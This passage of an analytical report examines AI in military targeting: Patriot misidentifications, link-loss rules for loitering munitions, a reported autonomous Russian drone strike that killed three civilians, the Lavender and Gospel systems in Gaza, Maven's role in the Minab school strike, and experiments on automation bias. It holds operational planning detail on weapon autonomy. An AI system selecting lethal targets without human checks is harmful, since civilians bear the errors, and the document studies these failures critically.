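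US Central Command gave a narrower explanation. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the command found that a failed transponder led the system to misidentify the aircraft, and that the crew fired within its procedures and rules of engagement. The British board also found that the crew had followed the rules, but it counted the rules among the causes. The board's conclusion is more useful to a planner because transponders sometimes fail, and a safe procedure should not let one failure lead to a missile launch.

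The other fatal case shows that adding approvers may not help. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook a Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. If all three relied on the same tracks or the same classification rules, their agreement added almost no independent confirmation. Central Command took more than 20 months to release the investigation report and recommended no disciplinary action.

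The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, also reviewed Patriot's performance. According to SpaceNews, its summary concluded that the systems had too much autonomy and that their operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. The British board also listed "autonomous" operation as a factor, but it meant that the battery worked without full links to its headquarters. Both descriptions fit the Tornado case. A person launched the missile, so the battery formally belonged to the first of the three arrangements. In practice, the crew had one minute to decide and one symbol to go on, and their training encouraged automation bias, so the computer's classification largely determined the decision to fire.

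Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the Defense Science Board, which called the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise" and wondered why nobody had fixed it permanently. Crews aboard ships have made similar mistakes since. In December 2024, the USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, hours after its strike group launched its first attack on Houthi targets. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the loss to many issues, some of them systemic.

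### When the data link fails

The Patriot crew had lost most of its view of the airspace before it had to decide. The operator of the loitering munitions could lose every view at once if the enemy jams the data link. Under the plan, unarmed munitions then stay unarmed, and attacks near houses or after 05:30 are prevented unless the operator confirms them. The difficult case is a munition that is already armed over open farmland when the link fails at 05:00.

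While the operator is in contact with the munition, they can recall it for any of the reasons in the plan. Once contact is lost, nobody can recall it, and it can't use the option in Directive 3000.09 of requesting further input. The planners therefore have to choose beforehand whether it will then continue, wait or return.

The case for continuing is strongest in the first moments, because the operator has only just seen the area. That information soon goes out of date. A vehicle at 40 km/h can drive from the edge of the 10 km square to its centre in seven and a half minutes, so after that time any vehicle on a road in the square may be one that nobody has checked. A planner can work out how long the information stays current for each part of the square by dividing the distance to the nearest unwatched road by the speed of traffic. If that road is 2 km away, the limit is three minutes. People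 on foot are slower, but someone leaving a farmhouse can walk out of the 150-metre zone that protects it in less than two minutes.

Waiting uses fuel and exposes the munition to fire, but it gives the link a chance to recover. Many interruptions are short, for instance when a hill blocks the signal. Returning ends the danger to people in the search area but endangers allied troops, because an armed munition that nobody can contact has to fly back over them. Some munitions cannot land, so they "return" by disarming and crashing in a field that the staff has chosen and checked.

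For this mission, the plan could combine the choices:

1. As soon as the signal drops, the munition starts no new dive.
2. If the signal is still missing after ten seconds, the munition flies to a holding point over empty fields and waits for up to five minutes.
3. If the link returns, the operator checks the latest video before letting the munition search again.
4. If it does not return, the munition disarms and goes to the landing site or the disposal field.

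A munition that is already diving should normally complete its dive. The plan permitted the dive, and breaking off close to the ground could send the munition into something nobody chose to hit.

The drawback of this rule is that an enemy who can jam the link for five minutes can send every armed munition away. The staff has to plan for that, perhaps by keeping crewed aircraft with anti-radar missiles ready or by delaying the crossing. If neither is possible and the enemy would probably use the radars to shoot down a transport aircraft full of soldiers, the joint task force commander may decide to let the munitions continue in the parts of the square without roads or houses. The commander should make that choice before launch and put a time limit on it. Over open sea, with no shipping nearby, the limit could be much longer.

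A less drastic response to jamming is what drone makers call "last mile" guidance. An operator selects a target over the link, and the drone's software then tracks it and completes the attack even if the signal fails. As Outlook India points out, resistance to jamming does not by itself make a drone an autonomous weapon. The drone only pursues what a person has chosen. But if smoke hides the target, the software may fix on a similar vehicle beside it, and the operator can no longer correct the error. This risk decreases the closer the drone is to the target when the operator hands over control.

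### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing drone, struck a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. According to a *New York Times* investigation reported in El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos*, operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station. Once it was close, its software chose the exact object to hit, most likely propane tanks.

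If that account is right, the drone went beyond last-mile guidance, because no person selected the final target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence for it. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. About six flew together, and none transmitted a radio signal. Inside, investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said its contents were unencrypted and included images of the terrain for navigation and code showing which kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise.

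The missing antenna suggests that nobody was steering the drone by radio, but a drone with an ordinary autopilot can also fly a programmed route without a radio link. The *Times* argues that such a drone would not need an Nvidia computer. This is only partly convincing, because the computer could be there for navigation, since matching camera images to stored terrain takes a lot of computing power. The recognition code is much stronger evidence of target selection, but so far the public knows of it only through descriptions by Ukrainian officials and experts, whose country is at war with Russia.

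The officials showed reporters the wreckage of two drones of this kind, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that each contained a Jetson Orin. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Even complete access to that drone's code would show only what it was able to do. Investigators would need a record of its last detections to establish what it did on that flight, and neither account mentions one. Outlook India adds that Russia has not publicly confirmed autonomous targeting. Target selection by software is the best explanation of the published evidence, but outsiders cannot yet verify it.

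Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the *Times* that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Ukraine has run its own tests. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said a fully autonomous system had attacked fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea without killing any civilians. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024.

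People, not software, made the most important decision in Zaporizhzhia when they sent the drone to a petrol station. A petrol station is a civilian object unless its use makes it a military objective. If this one was civilian, the attack was unlawful whichever tank or pump the drone selected. Local air-defence officials say that Russia has repeatedly tested these drones on petrol stations in the city and on military recruitment centres. Russian forces often fly reconnaissance drones that can record attacks, so someone may have watched the strike live, but nobody could have stopped it, because the attacking drone had no antenna.

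The three people died when the drone hit a wall, so better target recognition would not have saved them. A direct hit on propane tanks might have killed more people. An estimate of civilian harm that counts only correct and mistaken attacks leaves out such accidents. The staff would also need to know how often the loitering munitions hit trees, cables or buildings on the way down, and could forbid any dive whose path crosses a house.

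## What happened when AI helped to select targets in Gaza and Iran

In Gaza and Iran, software helped prepare lists of targets, and people chose from those lists and approved the strikes. This differs from Zaporizhzhia, where software probably chose the final target while the drone was in the air. The campaigns in Gaza and Iran therefore test how well people can validate and approve targets at high volume in wartime.

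Neither campaign followed NATO procedure, because Israel is not a member and the United States fought Iran under its own doctrine. NATO's six phases still help show where each process went wrong. The evidence is uneven because both governments have kept most of their records secret and the fullest accounts come from officers and officials who spoke anonymously.

### The Gospel and Lavender

Israel began its air campaign in Gaza after Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023 and killed about 1,200 people. One of Israel's AI systems, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), recommends buildings and other structures as targets. The military confirmed this on its website that autumn, saying that the system extracts intelligence automatically and recommends a target, which an analyst then compares with their own identification. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had already said that the system produced about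 100 targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza, where analysts had once produced about 50 a year.

Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist, published the first detailed criticism in *‘A mass assassination factory’* (2023), for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call. His sources said that the file on a potential target, including a family home, usually contained an estimate of how many civilians would die. If so, the commanders had this estimate and accepted the harm.

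Lavender reportedly dealt with people. The military has never confirmed the system in the form that Abraham described in *‘Lavender’* (2024), which relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They described this sequence:

1. Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely their data resembled the data of known members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.
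2. Commanders chose the score above which someone counted as a suspected militant. At its longest, the list contained about 37,000 people.
3. An officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that it belonged to a man.
4. A separate tracking program alerted the staff when the man entered his home.
5. Aircraft bombed the house, often with unguided bombs if the man was a junior member.

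The same officers said the military allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior member in the first weeks of the war, and on several occasions more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander.

The officers also said that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. The military had reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand before it adopted the lists. If that sample came from the people Lavender had marked, about 3,700 of the 37,000 had no real link to an armed group. A sample of 400 would leave a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the number could be between roughly 2,600 and 4,800. Even when a match was correct, an attack on that person was not necessarily lawful, since Hamas also employed people in civilian jobs. The person could also be somewhere else, because phones change hands and a program that tracks a phone can lead an aircraft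 to another person, such as the target's brother.

Spending only twenty seconds on each name was partly a choice. Reviewing 37,000 names at that speed takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the review would take about 6,200 hours, which about 77 analysts could finish in ten eight-hour days. Analysts who know the armed groups well are scarce, but a large intelligence service could have found some of them or reviewed a shorter list.

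### The denial, and what has come out since

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether a person is one. It described the system in Abraham's report as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must examine every target independently and that commanders assess proportionality for each strike.

The dispute is partly about words, since a database that returns a score can reasonably count as a tool for analysts. The important disagreement is whether officers treated the score as sufficient grounds for an attack, and the military's general statement about its rules doesn't show what they did in October 2023. A public lecture from early 2023 weakens the denial somewhat. In it, the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described using machine learning to find members of Hamas during the 2021 war,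 though he also said that people made the decisions.

Claims about review time are supported by less evidence than their frequent repetition suggests. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, states that operators in Gaza spent "mere seconds" approving a strike but gives no source. The main source is still the officers Abraham interviewed. They had first-hand knowledge, but outsiders cannot tell how many strikes their description covers.

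Evidence about how many civilian deaths the Israeli military permitted became much stronger in December 2024, when the *New York Times* published *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters*. The article drew on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, the limit had often been zero and had rarely reached ten. The military acknowledged that it had changed its rules after the Hamas attack, and maintained that its methods were lawful.

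The *Times* also found weaknesses outside Lavender's scoring of people. Officers estimated how many civilians were in a building partly from phone use across the neighbourhood, and aircraft sometimes struck several hours after anyone had last located the target. In that time, the target could leave the building and a family could return to it.

In terms of NATO's targeting phases, people exercised little judgement in two. In the first, commanders set a high limit on civilian deaths and applied it to low-ranking targets. In the second, if Abraham's sources are right, reviewers glanced at targets instead of validating them. Positive identification should have caught a wrong name, but confirming that someone is a man doesn't establish his function or location. A reviewer would have needed to see why the score was high, how old each piece of evidence was, and who was using the phone that day.

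### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. They divided the targets by area and type, according to Stewart and Ali's Reuters report, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. Israel attacked missile sites in the west, while American forces attacked targets in the south, including naval ones.

The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg investigation, reports more than 1,000 Iranian targets in the first 24 hours. The two countries claimed to have hit 4,000 in four days, which Hehir notes is more than the coalition against the Islamic State hit in its first six months.

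American officials have confirmed that AI helped with the airstrikes but have disclosed little about which tasks it did. Most of the detail comes from people involved in an internal Pentagon investigation who spoke to Bloomberg. They said Maven was used after the first intelligence inputs and before the later reviews. In past conflicts, staffs had taken hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and check how each one fitted the operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes.

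Claude's role is less certain. A War on the Rocks commentary describes Maven as running Claude, the Anthropic model at the centre of the supplier dispute, and credits the combination with helping to generate and prioritise targets. It does not separate what Claude did from what the rest of Maven did. The distinction matters because summarising reports about a naval base and ranking the base above another target would need different checks for mistakes.

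According to all the accounts, people approved the strikes. American procedure involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. The public does not know how long each of them spent on a typical target in February.

### How a school in Minab became a target

On the first morning of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city of about 76,000 people near the Strait of Hormuz. The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

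The table follows the site from its database entry to the strike. It draws on the Los Angeles Times and on The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which retells the Bloomberg investigation and adds some details. The questions in the last column are inferred from the checks in targeting doctrine.

| Time | What happened | What a reviewer could have asked |
|---|---|---|
| Years before the war | US analysts recorded the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility | What evidence shows who uses this building, and how old is it? |
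| By about 2017 | Builders separated the school from the base with walls and its own entrances | Is this building still part of the compound? |
| 2018 | Satellite images showed bright walls, a football pitch and play markings | Why would a naval base have these? |
| 2019 | An analyst noted the changes in a system with no connection to the main targeting database | Has anyone written about this site elsewhere? |
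| February 2026 | The old entry went into Maven with other potential targets, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day | Does the high rank rest on any recent evidence? |
| Before launch | Staff remained highly confident in the label, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Who will be inside on a Saturday morning? |

People therefore introduced the error years before anyone used Maven on the target. Claude cannot have created the label either, because it is older than the model. It is not publicly known whether Claude later summarised or ranked the entry.

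According to The Free Press Journal, an earlier *New York Times* report found that targeting officials had used satellite imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school. But an image taken seven years before the strike would date from early 2019, when the walls and the pitch were already visible in commercial satellite images. Either the image was older than reported, or it showed the buildings and nobody recognised them as a school. A rule about the age of images would catch the first mistake, but catching the second requires an analyst who examines the image before reading its label.

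Searching the no-strike list might have helped, but it is not publicly known whether anyone did or whether the school was on it. If analysts had recorded the location only as a military facility, a search would have found nothing and seemed to confirm that the site was safe to attack. Information about the school was easy to find elsewhere. It had its own website, and within days Reuters used archived copies to place the school next to the Revolutionary Guard compound.

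The estimate of civilian harm was no safeguard either, because analysts make it on the assumption that the target has been correctly identified. An analyst who believed the building was military would not have counted anyone inside as a schoolchild.

This kind of failure happened long before AI-supported targeting. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after analysts mistook it for a Yugoslav military supply office. The databases that should have prevented the attack still listed the embassy at its old address.

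### Maven's part in the error

Maven contributed in at least two ways. It passed the old label along quickly, and some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain where that expectation came from. Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said that users often develop an understanding that differs from the contract.

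Even if Palantir's defence is correct about the contract, a serious problem may remain. The data would have gone unchecked if the staff thought that Maven was checking it and Palantir thought that the staff was. Writing a list of the checks that the software does not perform would have taken very little effort.

After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. This suggests software could have helped in February, although nobody has published how many bad entries the function misses. Staff who expected too much of the old version could easily do the same with the new one.

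Speed also cut into the time for human checks, but the most useful check, comparing a building with a recent image, would have taken little time. If an analyst needs ten minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets takes about 167 hours, or one eight-hour day for 21 people. Many of the targets, such as warships, would not have needed this check because they could not be mistaken for a school.

Human approval did not make up for the missing check. Witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In Minab, another approver would have made little difference if that person had read the same label. Patriot crews had the same problem in 2003, when they shot down an American fighter after several posts agreed on one wrong identification.

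The weakest point was therefore in phase 2, target development. The missiles hit the building the staff had selected, but validation should have caught the error, because the evidence of the building's function was years old. A last check in phase 5 could also have caught it, since those who carry out an attack have time to check a fixed building.

It is unclear whether anyone could have prevented the second hit. A photo caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) mentions two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart, but a munitions expert consulted by Reuters thought that images and video pointed to simultaneous or nearly simultaneous strikes on the school and the neighbouring compound. In 40 minutes, someone might have seen children running from the first explosion and redirected or aborted the second missile, but nearly simultaneous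 strikes would have left no time to do so.

### The investigations and the number of deaths

The Trump administration first tried to blame Iran for the Minab school strike. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. Some Pentagon staff had known within hours that American forces were responsible. In March, Central Command appointed a general from outside the command to investigate.

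The officials involved described to Bloomberg an accumulation of smaller failures, including outdated intelligence, compressed planning, too much reliance on AI and cuts to the civilian-harm teams. They said the investigation had found no single catastrophic decision. Their account is the closest thing to an official finding on the cause, but they spoke anonymously and the Pentagon has not endorsed it.

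Accounts of the investigation's progress also differ. The officials Bloomberg cited said that it had been all but complete for several months. But in July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), a summary of the same report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, adds that the final phase had not begun. The sources may have been describing two separate inquiries. In mid-October, advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth were planning to withhold the report until at least after the 3 November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

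Estimates of the number of deaths vary within a fairly narrow range. Early Iranian claims ran from 168 to 180. In April the prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks this down as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. Bloomberg counts at least 123 children among more than 150 dead. In March an Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that she doubted the figures, partly because some residents mentioned 65 dead boys at what reports called a girls' school. The prosecutor's later list includes 73 boys and 47 girls, so the school evidently taught both. This answers her objection only if the list, which comes from an Iranian official, is accurate.

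In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. The mission uses the "reasonable grounds" standard, as Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) notes, and this is lower than the proof a criminal court needs. It found no evidence of military use at the school and considered the building clearly recognisable as civilian. The same journalist had told Fox News that the school served the children of Revolutionary Guard sailors, but even if that is true, it does not make the school a military objective.

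The UN mission's account of the cause differs from Bloomberg's. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports the mission's finding that American forces relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and did not verify it adequately. The officials Bloomberg cited described an old entry that nobody had corrected. Both accounts could be true if a report about a commander at the naval compound led the staff to choose a target whose record was already wrong. The two errors would require different checks, because a report of a person's whereabouts can be out of date within hours, while a building's function usually changes over months or years.

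The UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. But the staff reportedly had high confidence that the site was military, which suggests carelessness more than awareness of a risk. At least one analyst had noticed the changes in 2019, so the mission's case is stronger if it can count what the whole organisation knew than if it must show what the people who approved the strike knew. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, accepts that the mission alleged a reckless failure of verification but thinks it "could have said more to make a convincing case".

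The mission examined another American strike from the same day, on a sports complex in the city of Lamerd, which killed or injured 22 civilians. It criticised the choice of a missile that scatters metal fragments over a wide area. That choice would be a failure in phase 3, when the staff matches a weapon to the target, and better target recognition would not have prevented it. Central Command has denied launching any strikes into Lamerd that day.

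### Political choices and software compared

In both campaigns, civilian deaths depended on how many attacks the force made and how many civilians each attack killed. Software mainly increased the number of attacks, by supplying targets faster than people could. Leaders influenced both factors by deciding how many targets they wanted, how much checking each target needed and how many civilian deaths they would accept.

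In Gaza, the number of civilians that officers were permitted to kill in a strike explains much of the civilian death toll by itself. Without Lavender, the limit of 20 civilians would still have allowed an officer to bomb a junior fighter's home with his family inside, though there would have been fewer such strikes because analysts would have found fewer names. If the military had used Lavender under the limits of earlier wars, commanders would have had to reject many strikes on homes even when the name was correct. The limit was the decisive choice for civilians who died beside a real fighter, while Lavender's error rate mattered most to the people it wrongly marked and to their families and neighbours.

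Minab was different because the staff thought it was attacking a naval facility. Nobody had knowingly accepted the deaths of 120 children to hit a target, so a lower limit on expected civilian deaths would not have stopped the missiles. Old data was the main cause. The political choice that mattered was the pace, because a staff that must attack more than 1,000 targets in a day uses more old entries from its target list. If one entry in 500 is for a site that has become civilian and nobody has corrected it, the staff should expect 0.2 such mistakes when it attacks 100 listed sites without a fresh check, and two when it attacks 1,000.

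The attackers could have avoided that pace in Iran more easily than a country defending itself could. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit pre-planned targets is not comparable to an emergency, especially when a government starts the operation by choice. The best argument for the rush is that a surprise attack could paralyse Iran's forces before they fired back, which might have saved American and Israeli lives. That argument supports striking missile launchers and warships in the first hours, but it is a weaker reason to strike a building the same morning when nobody had recently checked what it was for.

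The software still contributed to what went wrong in both cases. A list of 37,000 names made a 20-second review look practical, and a system that combined more than 150 sources of data made it easy to believe that at least one source would have revealed a school. But the present evidence does not show that AI was the main cause at Minab. If staffs respond only by restricting AI, the old entries will remain in the database.

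Hehir raises another problem that correct identification would not solve. Thousands of civilians could die in a day of 1,000 strikes even if each strike is lawful, because the legal test of proportionality applies to each attack separately. A commander can cap the total. Israel's command reportedly set a limit of 500 civilians endangered per day on 8 October 2023 and removed it two days later.

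## Testing whether human approval was real judgement

People approved the strikes in Gaza and Minab, and a person launches every autonomous munition, so approval alone is weak evidence that anyone judged the attack. Many states and campaigners therefore call for "meaningful human control", which means more than putting a person's name on a machine's result. Ekelhof (2018) observes in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* that most participants in the debate want some human control but disagree about whether people should control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack.

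While the data link works, the operator can recall the loitering munitions that search for radars, but over open farmland before 05:30 the software selects each radar. A person then controls the weapon, but not the critical function of selecting targets or each attack. Whether the munitions count as under human control therefore depends on which of these three a person must control.

### Control across the whole process

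Roorda and Ekelhof both argue that this debate pays too much attention to the last few seconds. Their case rests on four premises:

1. Targeting is a long series of decisions. People select targets in several phases, mostly well before anyone releases a weapon.
2. The law governs the effects of an attack, so a force can comply through the way people choose to use a weapon.
3. Every use of force has a point after which nobody can change the result, and a person decides whether to pass it.
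4. The earlier phases give that person enough knowledge to judge what will happen.

Roorda calls the choice in the third premise the central decision. A sniper makes it when pulling the trigger. With a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight, it comes when they can no longer redirect it. With a platform that hunts tanks by itself, it comes at launch.

On this account, the F-16 pilot who bombs through cloud has not lost control of the attack, and the same munition may be acceptable over farmland but not over a town. A commander who is uncertain can tighten the limits, pick another weapon or wait. Roorda therefore thinks "meaningful human control" adds little to existing law. He would use it to set standards for the people who use a weapon, but rejects it as grounds for banning a technology.

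The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which is a factual claim. A staff can follow every phase and still leave the person who makes the irreversible decision badly informed.

### Objections and replies

When control is spread across a process, there may be nobody who judged the attack as a whole. In the radar example, an analyst checks that the software knows the radar models, a weapons specialist estimates the blast, and a lawyer checks the exclusion zones. All three can do their work well without anyone asking whether the crossing still requires these radars to be silent. Ekelhof quotes a warning in US Air Force doctrine that staffs absorbed in daily details can slip into "blind target servicing".

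Roorda's answer to this is the central decision, in which one identifiable person must be convinced that the effects will be lawful, and must otherwise postpone or cancel. That works in principle, but the person usually reads a summary written by others, and a wrong summary can be convincing. The approach therefore works only if that person had some way to discover the mistake.

A second difficulty is that AI now shapes the earlier phases on which the argument relies. In 2015 Roorda considered machines that take over the whole process, from setting goals to launching weapons, and dismissed the idea as unrealistic. He did not examine the intermediate case, in which software proposes and ranks targets while people keep every formal decision. Ekelhof examined it in 2018. She accepts that software can influence an attack as much by determining what people see as by releasing a weapon, and possibly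 more.

She replies that a loss of control is possible but not inevitable, because software can also show people more. At the time, analysts could process only 10 to 15% of the drone video they received, so most of it influenced no decisions. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks staffs used to examine everything, but it is weaker if the staff can't find out what the software left out, because a systematic omission is more dangerous than a random one.

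Dynamic targeting poses a different problem because it compresses several phases into minutes. Roorda notes that such attacks still need approval from someone with target engagement authority, and he advises planners to limit operations likely to lead to them. Staffs can also prepare for types of target in advance, as they do for missile launchers, but they can only gather the facts about a particular vehicle once they have seen it.

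### The Kabul strike of August 2021

On 29 August 2021, an American drone crew followed a white Toyota through Kabul for about eight hours. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans, and American forces had intelligence warnings of another attack. Military staff believed the driver was moving explosives for the Afghan branch of Islamic State. He was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation and was carrying containers of water. The crew fired a missile that killed him and nine others, seven of them children.

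Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of law. He blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. The video showed a child at the house two minutes before launch, but Said thought only someone looking for a child would have noticed. He recommended that strike teams include someone whose job is to challenge the prevailing view.

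No public account blames AI for the error in Kabul. The first suspicion gave everyone an explanation that each new observation seemed to fit, as a software label can. People watched for eight hours and added observations without testing that explanation. Removing software from a targeting process would therefore not guarantee that people use their judgement. Kabul is an awkward case for the process-wide account, because several people took part and all of them reasoned from the same mistake.

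### Experiments with machine advice

Researchers can measure how often people abandon a correct answer because a machine disagrees, which a headquarters can rarely do. Accepting a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias. The opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the best-known earlier result with a military theme. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could switch. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with the least background in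 AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount, and 16% among those with the most. The pattern suggests that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But switching was sometimes the right choice, because some recommendations were correct.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough for participants to check the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for civilians.

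Military training may explain part of that gap, but the experiment cannot establish this. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% correct in practice rounds, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than chance, and people who can do a task need less advice. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, so skill may not account for all of it. The civilians also took part three years earlier than the cadets and came from nine countries.

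Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6% of the time when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues count this as good calibration, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. The same habit would help an officer who has an honest test report but mislead one whose supplier exaggerates.

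They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the rounds. This figure is hard to interpret, because if half the recommendations were correct, people would have rejected about nine in ten of the correct ones. It probably includes rounds in which people kept an answer that the AI had just confirmed.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much stronger deference in a simulated drone mission with 135 people at a university and 423 online. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then returned without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it was marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and participants chose again, then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot introduced itself as fallible, and its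 opinions were random.

When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer 58% of the time in the first group and 67% in the second. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54% in the first group and from 65% to 41% in the second. When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became about 16 percentage points more confident, although its agreement contained no information. Appearance mattered little, since people still reversed their answer 65% of the time when a machine gave its opinion only in a text box.

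In an Australian experiment, trainee officers' decisions to shoot or hold fire did not differ significantly whether the labels on their screens were correct, wrong or missing. For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested 54 trainees in 2024, then another 27 with darker, blurred footage. Each played a gunner who had to decide whether to fire when a person produced a weapon, a camera or a phone. In one set of blurred clips, trainees were right 72% of the time with wrong labels, 69% with correct ones and 67% with none.

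Those samples are too small to rule out a moderate effect. Still, the trainees had plenty of room to improve with good labels. The team estimated that, in clear footage, they correctly held fire only about a third of the time when the person had an oddly shaped camera. They were usually confident even when they were wrong.

The most likely reason the results differ so much is that only some participants could check for themselves. Participants in the drone simulation no longer had the evidence and had only a faint memory to compare with the robot's opinion. The Australian trainees were watching the person, and the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. Training and task design also differed, and the percentages do not measure the same thing. Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases of disagreement, while the figures for cadets and civilians include rounds in which a person had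 already made the same mistake as the AI.

The effect of time pressure is harder to isolate. In the survey by Horowitz and Kahn, people switched their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave people less time, hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so any of the three could have caused the increase. In the drone simulation, people could think for as long as they liked and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. More time helps an approver who can use it to get new evidence.

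Explaining AI advice does not necessarily make it safer. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and online participants on decisions about teaching. Wrong AI suggestions led people to wrong decisions whether the suggestions were given as labels, written reasoning or highlighted text. Tutors over-relied on the AI less than the online participants overall, so expertise helped. Tutoring is very different from targeting, but a language model that gives reasons for identifying a warehouse as a missile depot may create the same problem, because people can mistake a fluent explanation for evidence.

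### From the laboratory to a headquarters

Holbrook and colleagues warn that their task does not model real military procedures. A headquarters has specialists, lawyers and other sensors, and no force would knowingly field software that guesses at random. The experiments may therefore overstate the danger.

They may also understate it. In the aircraft and drone tasks, participants committed to an answer before they received advice. An analyst whose screen already displays a label has no independent first opinion to defend. The advisers were also wrong far more often than good software would be, and frequent errors keep people alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. A reviewer who has seen 500 correct nominations may be poorly prepared to notice an error in the next one.

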